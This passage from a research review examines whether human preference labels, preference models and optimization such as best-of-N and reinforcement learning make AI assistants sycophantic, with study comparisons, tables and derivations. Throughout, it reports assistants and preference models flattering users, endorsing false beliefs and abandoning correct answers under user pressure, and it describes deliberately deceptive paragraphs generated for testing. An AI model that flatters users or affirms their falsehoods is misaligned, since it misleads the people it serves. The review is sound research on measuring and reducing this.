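The preference audits allow a loose comparison. Chatbot Arena voters judge responses to their own prompts, while HH-RLHF's crowdworkers, according to Bhattacharjee and colleagues, only play the user's part. If the conjecture is right, the tilt toward agreement should be larger in Chatbot Arena. It is larger for invalid moral claims (23.4 points versus 3.4 in HH-RLHF), but slightly smaller for unwarranted agreement overall. Neither result is strong evidence about authorship, because the datasets also differ in their prompts, the models that wrote the responses, and the instructions to labelers.

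A user's attitude may also matter. When Chatbot Arena users made an invalid claim but seemed open to feedback, voters favored the more challenging response by 3.5 points. When users made a valid claim and seemed closed to disagreement, voters favored the more validating response by 21.8 points. Someone who holds a false belief but wants to know the truth could be a better judge than an indifferent stranger.

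In the two advice experiments, the effect on ratings was, if anything, smaller when people discussed their own conflicts than when they imagined being someone else. But one experiment used a single written response and the other a whole conversation, so the comparison is confounded.

To test this properly, researchers could collect prompts containing false beliefs, generate a mixed pair for each, and have both the prompt's author and an independent person choose a response. If the groups' true rates of choosing endorsement were 60% and 55%, detecting the difference reliably would take roughly 1,500 judgments from each group. Neither Bhattacharjee and colleagues nor Cheng and colleagues set out to run this test.

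### The rater's state

Working conditions may also affect a person's choices. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) proposed that sustained stress could alter what raters reward. They define a rater state shift as a lasting, systematic change in things like a rater's mood and attention, caused by working conditions and wider pressures. If the shift changes the recorded preference, they call the result a rater state confound.

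In their model, each label depends on the rater's state, so a preference model learns an average over states. Suppose rested raters choose a warm, validating response 50% of the time and strained raters choose it 60% of the time. If strained raters supply 30% of the labels, the dataset will favor the validating response 53% of the time. Collecting more labels under the same conditions only gives a more precise estimate of the 53%.

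Labels carry less information if raters who share a workplace tend to shift their judgments together. With a correlation of 0.01 between any two labels, 1,000 labels carry about as much information as 91 independent ones. Companies often check label quality by measuring how much raters agree, but this check can miss a drift that all the raters share.

Rewarding emotional warmth differs from favoring agreement, because a strained rater might reward a warm response whether or not it endorses the user's beliefs. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer predictions and a plan for an audit, but no measurements of the effect. They acknowledge that most public evidence of psychological strain comes from people who moderate harmful content, with much less about people who rank AI responses. Some workers may do both jobs, which is one way the strain could carry over. The hypothesis is reasonable, but for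 now it adds little to estimates of how sycophantic human labels are.

If it is right, it would also make amplification harder to identify. A model that accurately learned the strained raters' preferences would seem to exaggerate human preferences when researchers compared it with a rested panel.

### Which humans to compare with

The same problem arises with any two groups of people. Suppose a preference model predicts that 60% of people will choose the response endorsing the brain myth. The model is more sycophantic than the independent labelers in the earlier example, who chose that response 50% of the time, but less sycophantic than the people who wrote the prompt, who chose it 80% of the time.

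To test whether training added a bias, the baseline should be the people who supplied the training labels, judging the same kinds of pairs under the same instructions. If researchers train a preference model on Chatbot Arena votes and compare it with crowdworkers, any difference could arise because the voters and crowdworkers judge differently. The mix of claims also has to match. HH-RLHF contains more valid claims, while Chatbot Arena contains more invalid claims and more users who seem closed to disagreement, so the average preference for agreement in one dataset is a poor baseline for prompts from the other.

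Experts would be a better standard for judging a preference model, but a model can fall short of experts simply because it copied non-experts faithfully. Even ordinary people often reject labels that other people supplied, so a human label can differ from what a person would say on checking. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, estimated how much each label in HH-RLHF harmed a preference model's performance on a small set of trusted examples. When human annotators reviewed 100 of the flagged labels, they judged 47 to be wrong. That isn't an error rate for the dataset, since the method had picked out suspicious labels, and the study covered a bias toward long responses as well as sycophancy.

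People's own writing may be a poor baseline for how much their labels favor agreement, because they can write little validation and still choose it when someone else provides it. In *Social Sycophancy*, Cheng and colleagues found that human answers to requests for advice offered emotional validation 22% of the time, compared with 76% for AI assistants. The same study found that preferred responses contained more validation than rejected ones.

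Users might also judge differently after reflection, and this is the hardest baseline to measure. Participants in the live chats rated their assistant right after the conversation. Those who had talked to the affirming assistant already rated how right they had been about one point higher on a seven-point scale, and they were less willing to repair the relationship. Asking them again a week later wouldn't necessarily reveal their unbiased judgment, because the assistant's advice had already changed what they believed. Researchers would have to show them the other side's account or wait to see how the advice turned out.

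## Preference models compared with human judges

To find out whether a preference model favors sycophancy more than people do, researchers need to know which response people chose from each pair the model scored. Most studies of sycophancy in preference models don't record this.

| Study | AI judges | Did people judge the same pairs? |
|---|---|---|
| Perez and colleagues | Preference models | No |
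| Sharma and colleagues | The preference model behind Claude 2 | In one of two comparisons |
| Bharadwaj and colleagues | Four trained preference models and three prompted judges | Yes |
| Fein and colleagues | Five trained preference models | No |

The oldest result comes from Perez and colleagues, whose preference models tended to favor the user's stated opinion. It doesn't include human choices on the same questions, so it can't show that the models favored that opinion more than their labelers did.

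### Persuasive paragraphs about misconceptions

Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions, including the myth that people use only ten percent of their brains. About 75 came from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common falsehoods, and about 50 from a podcast that debunks health fads. GPT-4 generated the rest, and one of the researchers checked them. In each prompt, a user stated a misconception and asked for a comment.

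There were three kinds of response:

- A bare correction, such as "I don't think that's right."
- An explained correction, which was a paragraph refuting the misconception.
- A sycophantic response, which was a paragraph arguing that the misconception was true.

The researchers produced the sycophantic paragraphs by telling a language model to deceive people with subtle, convincing arguments. They generated 4,096 versions for each misconception and kept the one that a preference model scored highest.

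Claude 2's preference model scored the sycophantic paragraph above the correction without an explanation for 95% of the misconceptions. It usually scored the correction with an explanation above the sycophantic paragraph, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic one higher 45% of the time.

Nobody asked people to compare the sycophantic paragraphs with bare corrections, so there is no human rate to set beside the 95% figure. The figure also doesn't separate a preference for agreement from a preference for detail, because the sycophantic response is a full paragraph selected from thousands and the correction is one sentence that gives no reasons. Some people might well pick the paragraph too, at least if they didn't know it was false.

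Five crowdworkers judged each pair of a sycophantic paragraph and an explained correction, giving 1,330 judgments. As far as anyone knew, the crowdworkers didn't hold the misconceptions themselves, and they were told not to check facts elsewhere. They tended to prefer the corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The preference model showed the same pattern.

Sharma and colleagues chart the human rates by difficulty but don't state them in the text, and they don't claim that the model was more sycophantic than the crowdworkers. The sample is also too small for the chart to settle the question. There were eight levels of difficulty, so the hardest had about 33 misconceptions, and the preference model's 45% rate there is about 15 of them. The margin of error is roughly 17 points either way, so the model's true rate on misconceptions of this kind could be anywhere from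 28% to 62%.

The design also puts Claude 2's preference model at a disadvantage, because picking the top scorer from 4,096 paragraphs tends to select ones that preference models overrate. The researchers made the selection with the preference model used to train an earlier assistant, and Claude 2's may have shared some of its errors.

Second, a misconception's difficulty was the probability that Claude 2 gave to it being true. Claude 2 gave 76% of the misconceptions a probability below 1%, so about six of the eight levels contain only claims it rated almost certainly false. The hardest level therefore holds the claims that Claude 2 was most likely to get wrong. A preference model from the same company probably has similar gaps in its knowledge, but people may have found other claims harder.

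Some of the hardest items are debatable, such as the claims that there is a sleep loss epidemic and that the keto diet is safe and effective for losing weight. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that some of the claims they label misconceptions may be true, and preferring a response that agrees with a true claim isn't sycophantic.

I think the experiment is good evidence that the preference model and the crowdworkers were both susceptible to well-written falsehoods, but very weak evidence that the model was more susceptible.

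### Flattering and neutral versions of one response

Bharadwaj and colleagues came closer to a direct test. They generated 100 questions that express an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" GPT-4o answered each question, then rewrote its answer to be more agreeable by validating the user's perspective and mirroring their language. It then rewrote that version to remove the agreeable language. The researchers compared the two rewritten versions, so any side effects of rewriting would appear in both.

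Three people judged each pair. The participants lived in the United States or the United Kingdom and had passed a test for work on AI tasks. They could call a tie and had to explain their choice.

The four trained preference models ranged from 2 to 27 billion parameters and were all trained on the same Skywork preference data. The three prompted judges were Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They were asked which response was better, or whether the two were equally good, and were given no list of criteria.

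The human majority vote favored the flattering version about 50% of the time, while the prompted judges chose it about 75% to 85% of the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the trained preference models' rate as similar to the human rate in one place and below it in another. So only the prompted judges were more sycophantic than people.

This is easy to miss because the study's best-known numbers are averages over five features. The average correlations mentioned earlier, −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a strong preference model, look like clear amplification, but the gap between models and people varied widely by feature. The trained models chose the longer response 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.7% for people, and the response with more jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9%. They chose responses with lists 89.5% of the time, about as often as people did. The average summarizes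 the study fairly but describes its sycophancy result poorly, so it is not good evidence that trained preference models amplify sycophancy.

The sycophancy result is also limited because the study measured only a preference for validation. An opinion about modern art can't be false in the way the brain myth is, and the rewriting instructions asked for more agreement, not for errors. A preference model could match people on this measure and still be worse than them at rejecting false claims.

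The sample was also only 100 pairs, so the difference between a model's rate and people's has a margin of error of about 12 points. The trained models are unlikely to have been far more sycophantic than people, but the study would probably have missed a model that chose flattery five points more often. A skew rate also can't show whether a model exaggerates the size of its preferences.

Another possible problem is that the participants weren't the people who had labeled the Skywork data. Bharadwaj and colleagues checked this in a sample of 2,500 training examples. The correlation between sycophancy and people's choices was about the same there as among the participants, so they seem to be a reasonable stand-in for the original labelers. (The labeling prompts in the paper's appendix cover lists, jargon and vagueness but not sycophancy, which makes this check harder to assess.)

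### Matching people's rate while disagreeing with them

The trained models chose flattery about as often as people did, yet their choice differed from the human majority on 40.6% of the sycophancy pairs. This can happen because the two measures count different things. Here is an invented example with 100 pairs:

| | People chose the flattering version | People chose the neutral version |
|---|---|---|
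| **Model chose the flattering version** | 30 | 20 |
| **Model chose the neutral version** | 20 | 30 |

People and the model each chose flattery on 50 pairs, so their skew rates are identical. But they made different choices on 40 pairs. The model chose flattery on 20 of these and people chose it on the other 20, so the differences cancel out in the skew rate, while the miscalibration rate counts all 40.

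Much of the 40% disagreement between the model and people probably comes from the human votes, even though the rate is close to the 50% that random guessing would produce.

Bharadwaj and colleagues report how consistently the three participants judged each pair. A unanimous vote counts as 1 and a two-to-one vote counts as 2/3, and they leave out pairs that ended in a tie or a three-way split. The average for sycophancy was 74.1% over 85 pairs, so the participants were unanimous on only about 19. Three people flipping coins would be unanimous a quarter of the time and would average 75% (0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 2/3). By this measure, the participants agreed on sycophancy no more than chance would predict. The average was higher for lists (80.7%) and vagueness (85.7%).

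This suggests that people were divided on most of the sycophancy pairs. The rate of about 50% probably did not come from nearly everyone liking flattery on half the questions and nearly everyone disliking it on the other half.

If so, even a perfect preference model would have a high miscalibration rate. Suppose opinion on every pair splits 56 to 44, sometimes for the flattering version and sometimes against it. A model that always chose the more popular response would still disagree with a panel of three about 41% of the time. The measured 40.6% is therefore compatible with both very good and mediocre trained models, so it isn't evidence of amplification.

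### Retraining against flattery

Bharadwaj and colleagues also tried to remove the biases. They took pairs from the training data in which neither response had the unwanted feature, and had GPT-4o add the feature to the rejected response. They then trained the preference models further on these pairs to teach the models to score the feature lower. The method worked well on jargon and vagueness, and left overall performance on RewardBench, a standard test of preference models, nearly unchanged.

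After retraining on 500 new sycophancy pairs, the models chose the flattering version 7.9 points less often, but their miscalibration rate rose from 40.6% to 44.4%. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the increase to overcorrection, because the models had already been choosing flattery less often than people did.

That explanation makes sense, but the change could be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for the change in miscalibration runs from −11.0 to +18.7 points, and the interval for the change in skew also includes zero. The human majorities are so noisy that even a real improvement would be hard to detect.

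A preference model that favors sycophantic responses less often than people do is a worse match for human choices, so its miscalibration rate is higher. It might still produce a less sycophantic assistant, and a developer who cares more about accuracy than approval could reasonably accept the higher rate.

### Why prompted judges might favor flattery

The prompted judges differed from people by 25 to 35 points, far more than the roughly 10-point margin of error on the human rate. But skewed rates can make a faithful judge look biased, so it's worth checking whether they could explain the gap.

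A judge could choose flattery more often than human panels without being more sycophantic than people. For example, if 53% of people preferred the flattering version on 80 pairs and 38% preferred it on another 20, panels of three would choose flattery about 50% of the time, while a judge that always picked the more popular response would choose it 80% of the time. But this requires a very particular pattern of opinion. If the pairs had that pattern, trained preference models that had learned people's preferences well should also have chosen flattery around 80% of the time. They chose it 50% of the time or less, so I think most of the gap between the judge and the panels is real.

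The human rate might also be too low as a baseline. Fifteen of the 100 pairs ended in a tie or a split vote, and the study counts a pair toward flattery only if a majority chose the flattering version. Without those 15 pairs, the human rate would be about 59%, which happens to equal the rate at which the more validating response won in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena when the responses differed. That baseline would shrink the gap but leave the prompted judges well above it. The participants were also judging validation of other people's opinions, and the people who held those opinions might have enjoyed it more.

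The study shows that using one of these judges in place of people would have made the labels more sycophantic, but it would be a stretch to say that the judges amplified sycophancy beyond the human labels they learned from. They are general-purpose assistants whose training data is mostly not public, and they didn't learn from anything like the participants' votes on these pairs. Their bias toward flattery could come from pretraining, from their developers' own preference training, or from instructions that never mentioned accuracy.

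*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) suggests one way this could happen. It separates what a judge perceives in two responses from how much weight the judge gives each quality. In the study, 21 prompted judges compared about 50,000 pairs, both overall and on 87 qualities such as clarity and correctness. When two judges chose different winners, they still agreed 85.9% of the time on which response had more of a given quality.

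The judges differed more in their priorities. Cao and colleagues estimated these priorities with a regression similar to the one Sharma and colleagues ran on human labels. One open model, Gemma-3-27B, gave more weight to empathy than to correctness. When the researchers kept each judge's perceptions but fitted new weights to reference labels, the judges' average agreement with those labels rose from 66.5% to 72.0%.

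So a prompted judge might recognize flattery about as well as a person does but reward it more. If so, developers could fix much of the problem by changing how the judge weighs the qualities it perceives. But Cao and colleagues weren't studying sycophancy, and their human comparison had seven people and 23 cases, nearly all chosen because AI judges disagreed on them. Agreement was also much lower on some qualities that matter for false beliefs. When two judges chose different winners, they agreed on which response was more factually accurate only 64.2% of the time.

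The three prompted judges in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study are now old, and newer ones could behave quite differently. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that 14 assistants released over the past few years agreed inappropriately at rates ranging from 0.18% to 47.88% when they had no personal information about the user. Judging responses is different from writing them, but I expect judges to vary a lot too.

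### Wrong suggestions on questions a model can answer

Fein and colleagues tested newer preference models on false claims, using multiple-choice questions from four benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge. For each model, they kept only the questions on which it gave the correct answer the highest score. They then added a suggested answer to the user's message and checked which answer scored highest.

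Deferring to the user might be sensible when a preference model can't tell which answer is right, so this filter removes those questions. On the remaining questions, the model had already picked the correct answer without help, so switching to a wrong suggestion is clearly a mistake.

| Preference model | Followed the user's wrong suggestion | Followed the user's correct suggestion |
|---|---|---|
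| DeBERTa (an older model) | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |

A perfectly accurate model would score 0% in the first column and 100% in the second. Every model followed wrong suggestions on at least 23.7% of the questions it could answer alone.

The second column helps interpret the first. DeBERTa chose the correct answer to every one of its questions before the user gave an opinion, but it switched away from that answer about 40% of the time when the user agreed with it. Sycophancy can't explain those switches. DeBERTa probably got some of these questions right by luck, and any change to the prompt could have altered its choice, so its 63.3% overstates how much it defers to users. Skywork Qwen 8B kept the correct answer 95.9% of the time when the user suggested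 it, so most of its 23.7% probably comes from the user's wrong suggestion.

The AllenAI model is the clearest case of deference. It almost always agreed with the user's suggested answer when that answer was correct, and it agreed more than half the time when the answer was wrong.

The study has no human baseline. A perfectly accurate judge would never follow a wrong suggestion, but human labelers sometimes do. Even a labeler who knows the answer might sometimes choose a response that agrees with the user, out of politeness or because the suggestion made them doubt themselves. If such labelers followed wrong suggestions 10% of the time, all five preference models would be more sycophantic than people, but at 45%, only DeBERTa and the AllenAI model would be.

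Even without a baseline, the three Skywork models suggest that something other than the labels affects how sycophantic a preference model is. They share a training pipeline but were built from different language models, and their rates of following wrong suggestions range from 23.7% to 43.1%. If they learned from the same labels, they can't all match the labelers. Size and the starting model are the likely explanations. An effect of size would fit Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's summary of Perez and colleagues, who found that sycophantic behaviors tended to change with a language model's scale. In that study, however, larger models were more sycophantic, while here the smallest Skywork model was the most sycophantic of the three.

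Fein and colleagues filtered the questions separately for each model, which weakens this argument. The smallest model was tested on a different set from the others, perhaps one with more questions it had answered correctly by luck. It followed correct suggestions only 84.0% of the time, which suggests that some of its answers were unstable. The gap between the two 8B models is smaller, at about seven points, and has no equally obvious explanation. That gap also doesn't show whether either model is above or below the human rate.

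### Why a simple correction failed

Fein and colleagues then tried to remove the biases directly from the preference models. A preference model turns each response into a long list of numbers, called activations, and computes a score from them. If a bias corresponds to a single direction in the space of these numbers, researchers should be able to find and delete that direction.

To find it, they averaged the activations for examples with the feature, averaged them for examples without it, and took the difference. This gives a direction p, scaled to length 1. For a response with activations h, they then calculated

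h′ = h − (p · h) p

which removes the part of h that lies along p and leaves the rest alone. The preference model computes its score from h′ instead of h.

The method reduced biases related to length, expressions of uncertainty and the position of an answer in a list, but it failed on sycophancy. Fein and colleagues couldn't reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with correct ones or making something else worse. They conclude that agreement with the user overlaps with useful signals in the models' activations.

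An overlap like this is to be expected when users are often right, because a model that has learned to reward agreement will lose some accuracy when it stops. The failure suggests that a simple fix may not work, whether the model copied the bias from its labels or exaggerated it. However, it rules out only the removal of a single direction. A method that made the correction depend on whether the user's claim was true might do better.

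### How a matching average can hide amplification

Bharadwaj and colleagues found trained models that matched people on flattery, while Fein and colleagues found trained models that often deferred to wrong suggestions. These results are compatible, and how preference models learn may explain why.

Training pushes a preference model's predictions toward the share of people who choose each response. If people chose the agreeing response in 57% of the training pairs, the model's average prediction for that response should be close to 57%, at least on similar pairs and if the model doesn't overfit.

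A preference model can match human judges on average and still be more sycophantic than they are on some types of pair, if it can't tell the types apart. Imagine 100 pairs in which one response agrees with the user more than the other. The user is right in 80 of them, and people choose the agreeing response 60% of the time. The user is wrong in the other 20, and people choose it 45% of the time. Overall, people choose agreement 57% of the time. A preference model that can't judge whether the user is right does best by predicting 57% for every pair. That amplifies sycophancy when the user is wrong, where it matters most, but an average over all the pairs would not show this.

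The model would also underestimate how often people choose the agreeing response when users are right, predicting 57% instead of 60%. Its error is smaller on each valid claim than on each false one because valid claims are more common in this example.

This is only a possible explanation. Fein and colleagues' models could identify the correct answers, so they weren't simply unable to tell whether the user was right, though they may not have fully used that information once the user made a suggestion. Nobody has compared preference models' predictions with their own labelers' choices on false claims alone.

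The data for such a test already exist. Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded 18,060 examples from HH-RLHF and found that the preferred responses were only slightly more likely than the rejected ones to contain inappropriate agreement. They didn't train a preference model on these labels, which they list as a limitation. Researchers could hold out the pairs in which exactly one response agreed with the user inappropriately and train a preference model on the rest of HH-RLHF. They could then compare the model's average predicted probability for the agreeing response with how often people chose it.

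If the held-out set had 2,500 pairs, the human rate would have a margin of error of about two points, so a model's predicted rate four points higher would fall outside it. The same pool of crowdworkers would have supplied both the training labels and the baseline. The automated grader would wrongly flag some pairs as containing inappropriate agreement, which would make the result less clear, but the same mislabeled pairs would affect both the model's figure and the human figure. Repeating the test on Chatbot Arena would show whether the answer depends on who does the labeling.

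## What happens when a model is trained against the preference model

Even when a preference model matches people's choices perfectly, best-of-N sampling or reinforcement learning can turn a slight preference for responses that endorse the user's view into a consistent one. The size of the change depends largely on how strongly developers optimize against the preference model, which is independent of how strongly people preferred those responses.

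### How training reweights responses

Shapira and colleagues write the trade-off between scoring well and staying close to the starting model as

maximize: average score − (1/β) × KL(policy, base)

The base policy is the model before preference training. Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the base policy's. It is the average of ln(policy probability / base probability) over the responses the policy writes. The number β sets the optimization pressure. A larger β weakens the penalty for moving away from the base policy, so training pushes harder toward high scores.

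For each prompt, one policy does better on this objective than any other:

π(y) = base(y) × e^(β r(y)) / Z

Training multiplies the original probability of each response y by exp(β r(y)), where r(y) is the response's score, then divides by Z so that the probabilities add up to 1.

To see why this policy is the best one, take logarithms, which gives β r(y) = ln(π(y) / base(y)) + ln Z. Substituting this for the score turns the objective, for any candidate policy, into

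(1/β) × ln Z − (1/β) × KL(candidate, π)

The first term is the same for every candidate. The KL term is zero when the candidate is π and positive otherwise, so no other policy can do better. Real training only approximates this optimum, because it adjusts one neural network for all prompts at once and stops after a limited number of steps.

Suppose the base policy endorses the brain myth in 30% of its responses and corrects it in 70%. The preference model scores every endorsement 0.5 higher than every correction, and β is 2. If corrections score 0, each has a weight of 1, and each endorsement has a weight of e^(2 × 0.5), or 2.72. Endorsements then have a total weight of 0.3 × 2.72 = 0.82, against 0.70 for corrections, so their share rises from 30% to 0.82 / 1.52, or about 54%.

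A gap of 0.5 means about 62% of people would choose the endorsing response. The preference model in this example doesn't exaggerate this preference, yet the policy's rate of endorsement nearly doubles.

Training adds β times the score gap between endorsing and correcting to the policy's log-odds of endorsing, so β multiplies people's preference. If the base policy endorsed and corrected equally often, a β of 1 would produce endorsement 62% of the time, matching people's choices. A β of 2 would produce 73%, and a β of 10 more than 99%. The objective is to maximize the score, not to match the share of people who like a response.

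Developers often want a policy to follow the majority preference consistently. If 62% of people prefer a clearer explanation, the policy should give it nearly every time. But this amplification is harmful when the majority prefers a falsehood.

Best-of-N sampling favors endorsements even more strongly in this example. With four draws, the preference model picks a correction only if all four responses are corrections, which happens 0.7⁴ = 24% of the time, so it picks an endorsement the other 76%. A score gap of 0.01 would give the same result, because only the order of the scores matters.

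### Theorems 1 to 3

Shapira and colleagues prove general versions of these calculations. Let g be 1 if a response endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it corrects it. Their Theorem 1 gives the exact change in the rate of endorsement on a prompt, for any β:

rate after − rate before = (1/Z) × Cov(g, e^(βr))

Cov is the covariance across the base policy's responses. It is positive when endorsing responses tend to have larger weights than corrections, so sycophancy rises exactly when the base policy's endorsing responses have the larger average weight. Because g is either 0 or 1, the formula simplifies to

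change = (1/Z) × p(1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀)

where p is the base policy's rate of endorsement, m₁ is the average weight of its endorsing responses, and m₀ is the average weight of its corrections. In the example, this is (1/1.52) × 0.21 × 1.72, or about 0.24, which takes the rate from 30% to 54%.

The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the base policy gives both kinds of response equally often. It falls to zero when the policy always gives the same kind, because there is no mix for reweighting to change. The table keeps the gap at 0.5 and varies the starting rate.

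| Base policy endorses | After training with β = 2 | After best-of-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.7% | 3.9% |
| 10% | 23% | 34% |
| 30% | 54% | 76% |
| 50% | 73% | 94% |
| 99% | 99.6% | Almost 100% |

Shapira and colleagues conclude that a base policy effectively avoids the problem if it is confident in its knowledge, whatever the user believes. That holds for modest pressure, but with a β of 10, the policy that started out endorsing the myth 1% of the time would end up endorsing it 60% of the time, because Z and the average weights also change with β.

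Knowing the correct answer also does not reliably protect a model from sycophancy. Yao and colleagues tested open models on questions they had answered correctly and measured how large a lead the correct answer had. When the suggestion "I think the answer is X" came before the question, post-trained models adopted the wrong answer 12% to 52% of the time, but rarely when the correct answer had a large lead. When the user sent the same sentence after the model had answered, the rate was 61% to 100%. The OLMo-2 models gave up all of the correct answers that had the largest leads.

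So p can be far from zero on prompts where the model knows the truth. It can also be so close to 1 that preference training cannot noticeably raise it.

Theorem 2 covers light optimization. If the covariance between g and the score itself, averaged over prompts, is positive, then there is some β₀ above zero such that every β up to β₀ makes the policy more sycophantic. For one prompt, the change is approximately

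change ≈ β × p(1 − p) × (average score of endorsing responses − average score of corrections)

In the example this gives 2 × 0.21 × 0.5 = 0.21, close to the exact value of 0.24. The last factor, 0.5, is the mean reward gap. By the proof of Theorem 4, this gap equals the tilt of the human labels under ideal conditions, so a small tilt in the labels is enough to determine the direction of the change.

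Theorem 3 does the same for best-of-N. Let U be a response's quantile, the chance that another response from the base policy scores no higher. Then

rate after − rate before = N × Cov(g, U^(N−1))

A particular draw wins if none of the other N − 1 draws scores higher, which has probability U^(N−1), and any of the N draws could be the winner. The proof assumes no ties for the top score. If the scores in the example differ very slightly within each group, corrections occupy the quantiles from 0 to 0.7 and endorsements those from 0.7 to 1. The average of U³ is then 0.09 for corrections and 0.63 for endorsements, so the share of endorsements rises by 4 × 0.21 × 0.55, or 46 points, again to 76%.

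The same formulas also amplify a preference against sycophancy. If the preference model scores responses that endorse the myth 0.5 lower, training with a β of 2 multiplies their weight by e^(−1), or 0.37, which cuts their rate from 30% to about 14%. At the original 30% rate, best-of-4 sampling picks an endorsement only if all four draws endorse the myth, which happens 0.8% of the time.

### When scores overlap

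Real scores vary a lot within each group, so a well-written correction can score higher than a clumsy endorsement. Suppose each group's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and endorsements still average 0.5 higher. Training with a β of 2 still gives 54% endorsements, because the spread multiplies both groups' average weights by the same amount. But best-of-4 now gives only about 41%, down from 76%. It is hard to say how much reinforcement learning a given N corresponds to without knowing the spread of the scores.

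The highest scores matter most when optimization is strong. Shapira and colleagues give an example in which every endorsing response scores 1 and corrections score 0, except for a few that score very high. If one correction in ten scores 3, for instance, corrections average 0.3, well below the endorsements. From a starting rate of 30%, an optimization strength β of 0.5 raises endorsement to 34%, but a β of 2 lowers it to 7%, because training then strongly favors the rare high-scoring corrections.

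Conversely, a preference model can favor corrections on average and still make the policy more sycophantic if a few responses that endorse the user's mistake score extremely well. The average score gap between corrections and endorsements reliably predicts the effect of training only when optimization is light, and developers don't usually know in advance whether theirs is.

### How often public preference models tilt toward agreement

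Shapira and colleagues measured the gap on question-answering prompts that Sharma and colleagues had released. In some, the user suggested an answer ("I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure"). In others, the user challenged the assistant's first answer without giving a reason.

For each prompt, a language model wrote 128 responses. It was instructed to support the user's stance in 64 and to put factual accuracy first in the other 64. Three public preference models trained on human comparisons, with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, then scored the responses.

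The endorsing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. The share was similar for all three models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. The preference models gave truthful corrections the higher average score on the other 60% to 70%.

The 30% to 40% figure is best treated as approximate. The two sets of instructions may have produced different styles as well as different conclusions, and Shapira and colleagues didn't control for length or warmth. A preference model that rewards an encouraging tone would then appear to reward agreement. Some of the prompts also don't involve a false belief, such as one in which the user asks for the assistant's favorite color and suggests blue.

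Nobody asked people to choose between these responses, either, so the experiment has no human baseline.

Shapira and colleagues next tested whether the sign of the gap predicts how optimization changes sycophancy. They divided the prompts into those with a positive gap and those with a negative one, then ran best-of-N on responses from a different model that had received only supervised fine-tuning. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the positive-gap prompts and fell on the negative-gap ones.

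This result supports the theory, but it isn't a demanding test. The same preference model sorted the prompts and picked the winners, so best-of-N was expected to follow that model's scores. The test does show that a gap measured on responses written to instructions carries over to responses that a different model writes without such instructions.

A public version of the model that had gone through reinforcement learning was more sycophantic across all prompts than the fine-tuned model. This can happen even if most prompts tilt toward correction, because the average in Theorem 2 gives more weight to prompts with larger gaps and to prompts on which the base policy is undecided.

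For example, suppose 35 of every 100 prompts have a gap of +0.5, and the base policy endorses the false belief half the time on them. The other 65 have a gap of −0.5, and the policy endorses the false belief only 5% of the time. With a β of 1, overall endorsement rises by about 3 points, even though the gap favors correction on nearly two-thirds of the prompts. The reinforcement learning probably also used a different preference model from the three that Shapira and colleagues had measured, which would make its result weaker evidence about those three.

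### Optimizing against Claude 2's preference model

Sharma and colleagues ran the same kind of experiment on a commercial system. For best-of-N, they sampled up to 32 responses from a version of Claude 1.3 trained only for helpfulness and used Claude 2's preference model to choose among them. They also measured sycophancy at intervals during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2.

Under best-of-N, the assistant's feedback on arguments became more biased toward the user's opinion, but the assistant became less likely to change its answers to suit a user's stated belief or to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. During reinforcement learning, its feedback also became more biased, and it repeated users' mistakes about poems more often.

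The poem results moved in opposite directions even though the preference model was the same. One possible reason is that the base policies differed, since the covariance in Theorem 1 depends on which responses the base policy produces. Another is that best-of-N only selects among responses to the test prompt, while reinforcement learning changes the whole network using other prompts, so behavior learned on one kind of prompt can spread to others. The mathematics treats each prompt separately, so it doesn't capture this spread.

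Sharma and colleagues also made a "non-sycophantic" preference model by changing only its input. Before the conversation, they inserted an exchange in which the user asks for truthful responses and the assistant agrees. Best-of-N with this version consistently produced less sycophantic responses than with the ordinary version.

This is evidence that some of the problem is avoidable. The preference model could evidently recognize more truthful responses when its input asked for them, but in normal use it gave truthfulness less weight. It's unclear whether the same request would have changed its labelers' choices in the same way.

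Another experiment reused the misconceptions from the test in which people and the preference model judged persuasive paragraphs. The researchers told Claude 1.3 to respond sycophantically and sampled 4,096 responses to each misconception. Claude 2's preference model then chose one, and a separate grader decided whether it refuted the misconception. Selecting responses with the preference model reduced sycophancy overall, but by less than selecting them with the truth-prompted version.

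On the hardest misconceptions, Claude 2's preference model chose a sycophantic response about 75% of the time, compared with about 25% for an ideal judge that always prefers a truthful response.

The 25% is probably the share of misconceptions for which none of the 4,096 responses was truthful, since the ideal judge would have chosen a truthful one if it could. Even if only one response in 1,000 were truthful, 4,096 draws would include at least one 98% of the time. So the policy almost never corrected the user on those misconceptions, and no judge could have found a truthful response among the ones it produced.

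The gap between 75% and 25% may overstate the preference model's failure, because the model chose from many more sycophantic responses than truthful ones. If one response in 1,000 is truthful, it compares the best of about four truthful responses with the best of more than 4,000 sycophantic ones. If scores in both groups follow bell curves with the same spread, truthful responses would need an average lead of about two and a half standard deviations for one of them to score highest half the time. A preference model that moderately favors truthful responses could therefore still pick a sycophantic one most of the time.

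A person choosing among 4,096 responses could also be misled by a very persuasive one. Without a human comparison, the 75% shows how far the preference model falls short of perfect judgment, but not how it compares with its labelers.

Sharma and colleagues point out that sycophancy was already present when reinforcement learning began, so pretraining and supervised fine-tuning probably also contributed to it.

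### How much preference training changes open models

Yang and colleagues measured these changes in ordinary training. In their nine comparisons of open models, preference training raised sycophancy in four, by an average of 4.2 points, lowered it in four, and left it unchanged in one. Averaged over all nine, sycophancy rose by about a quarter of a point.

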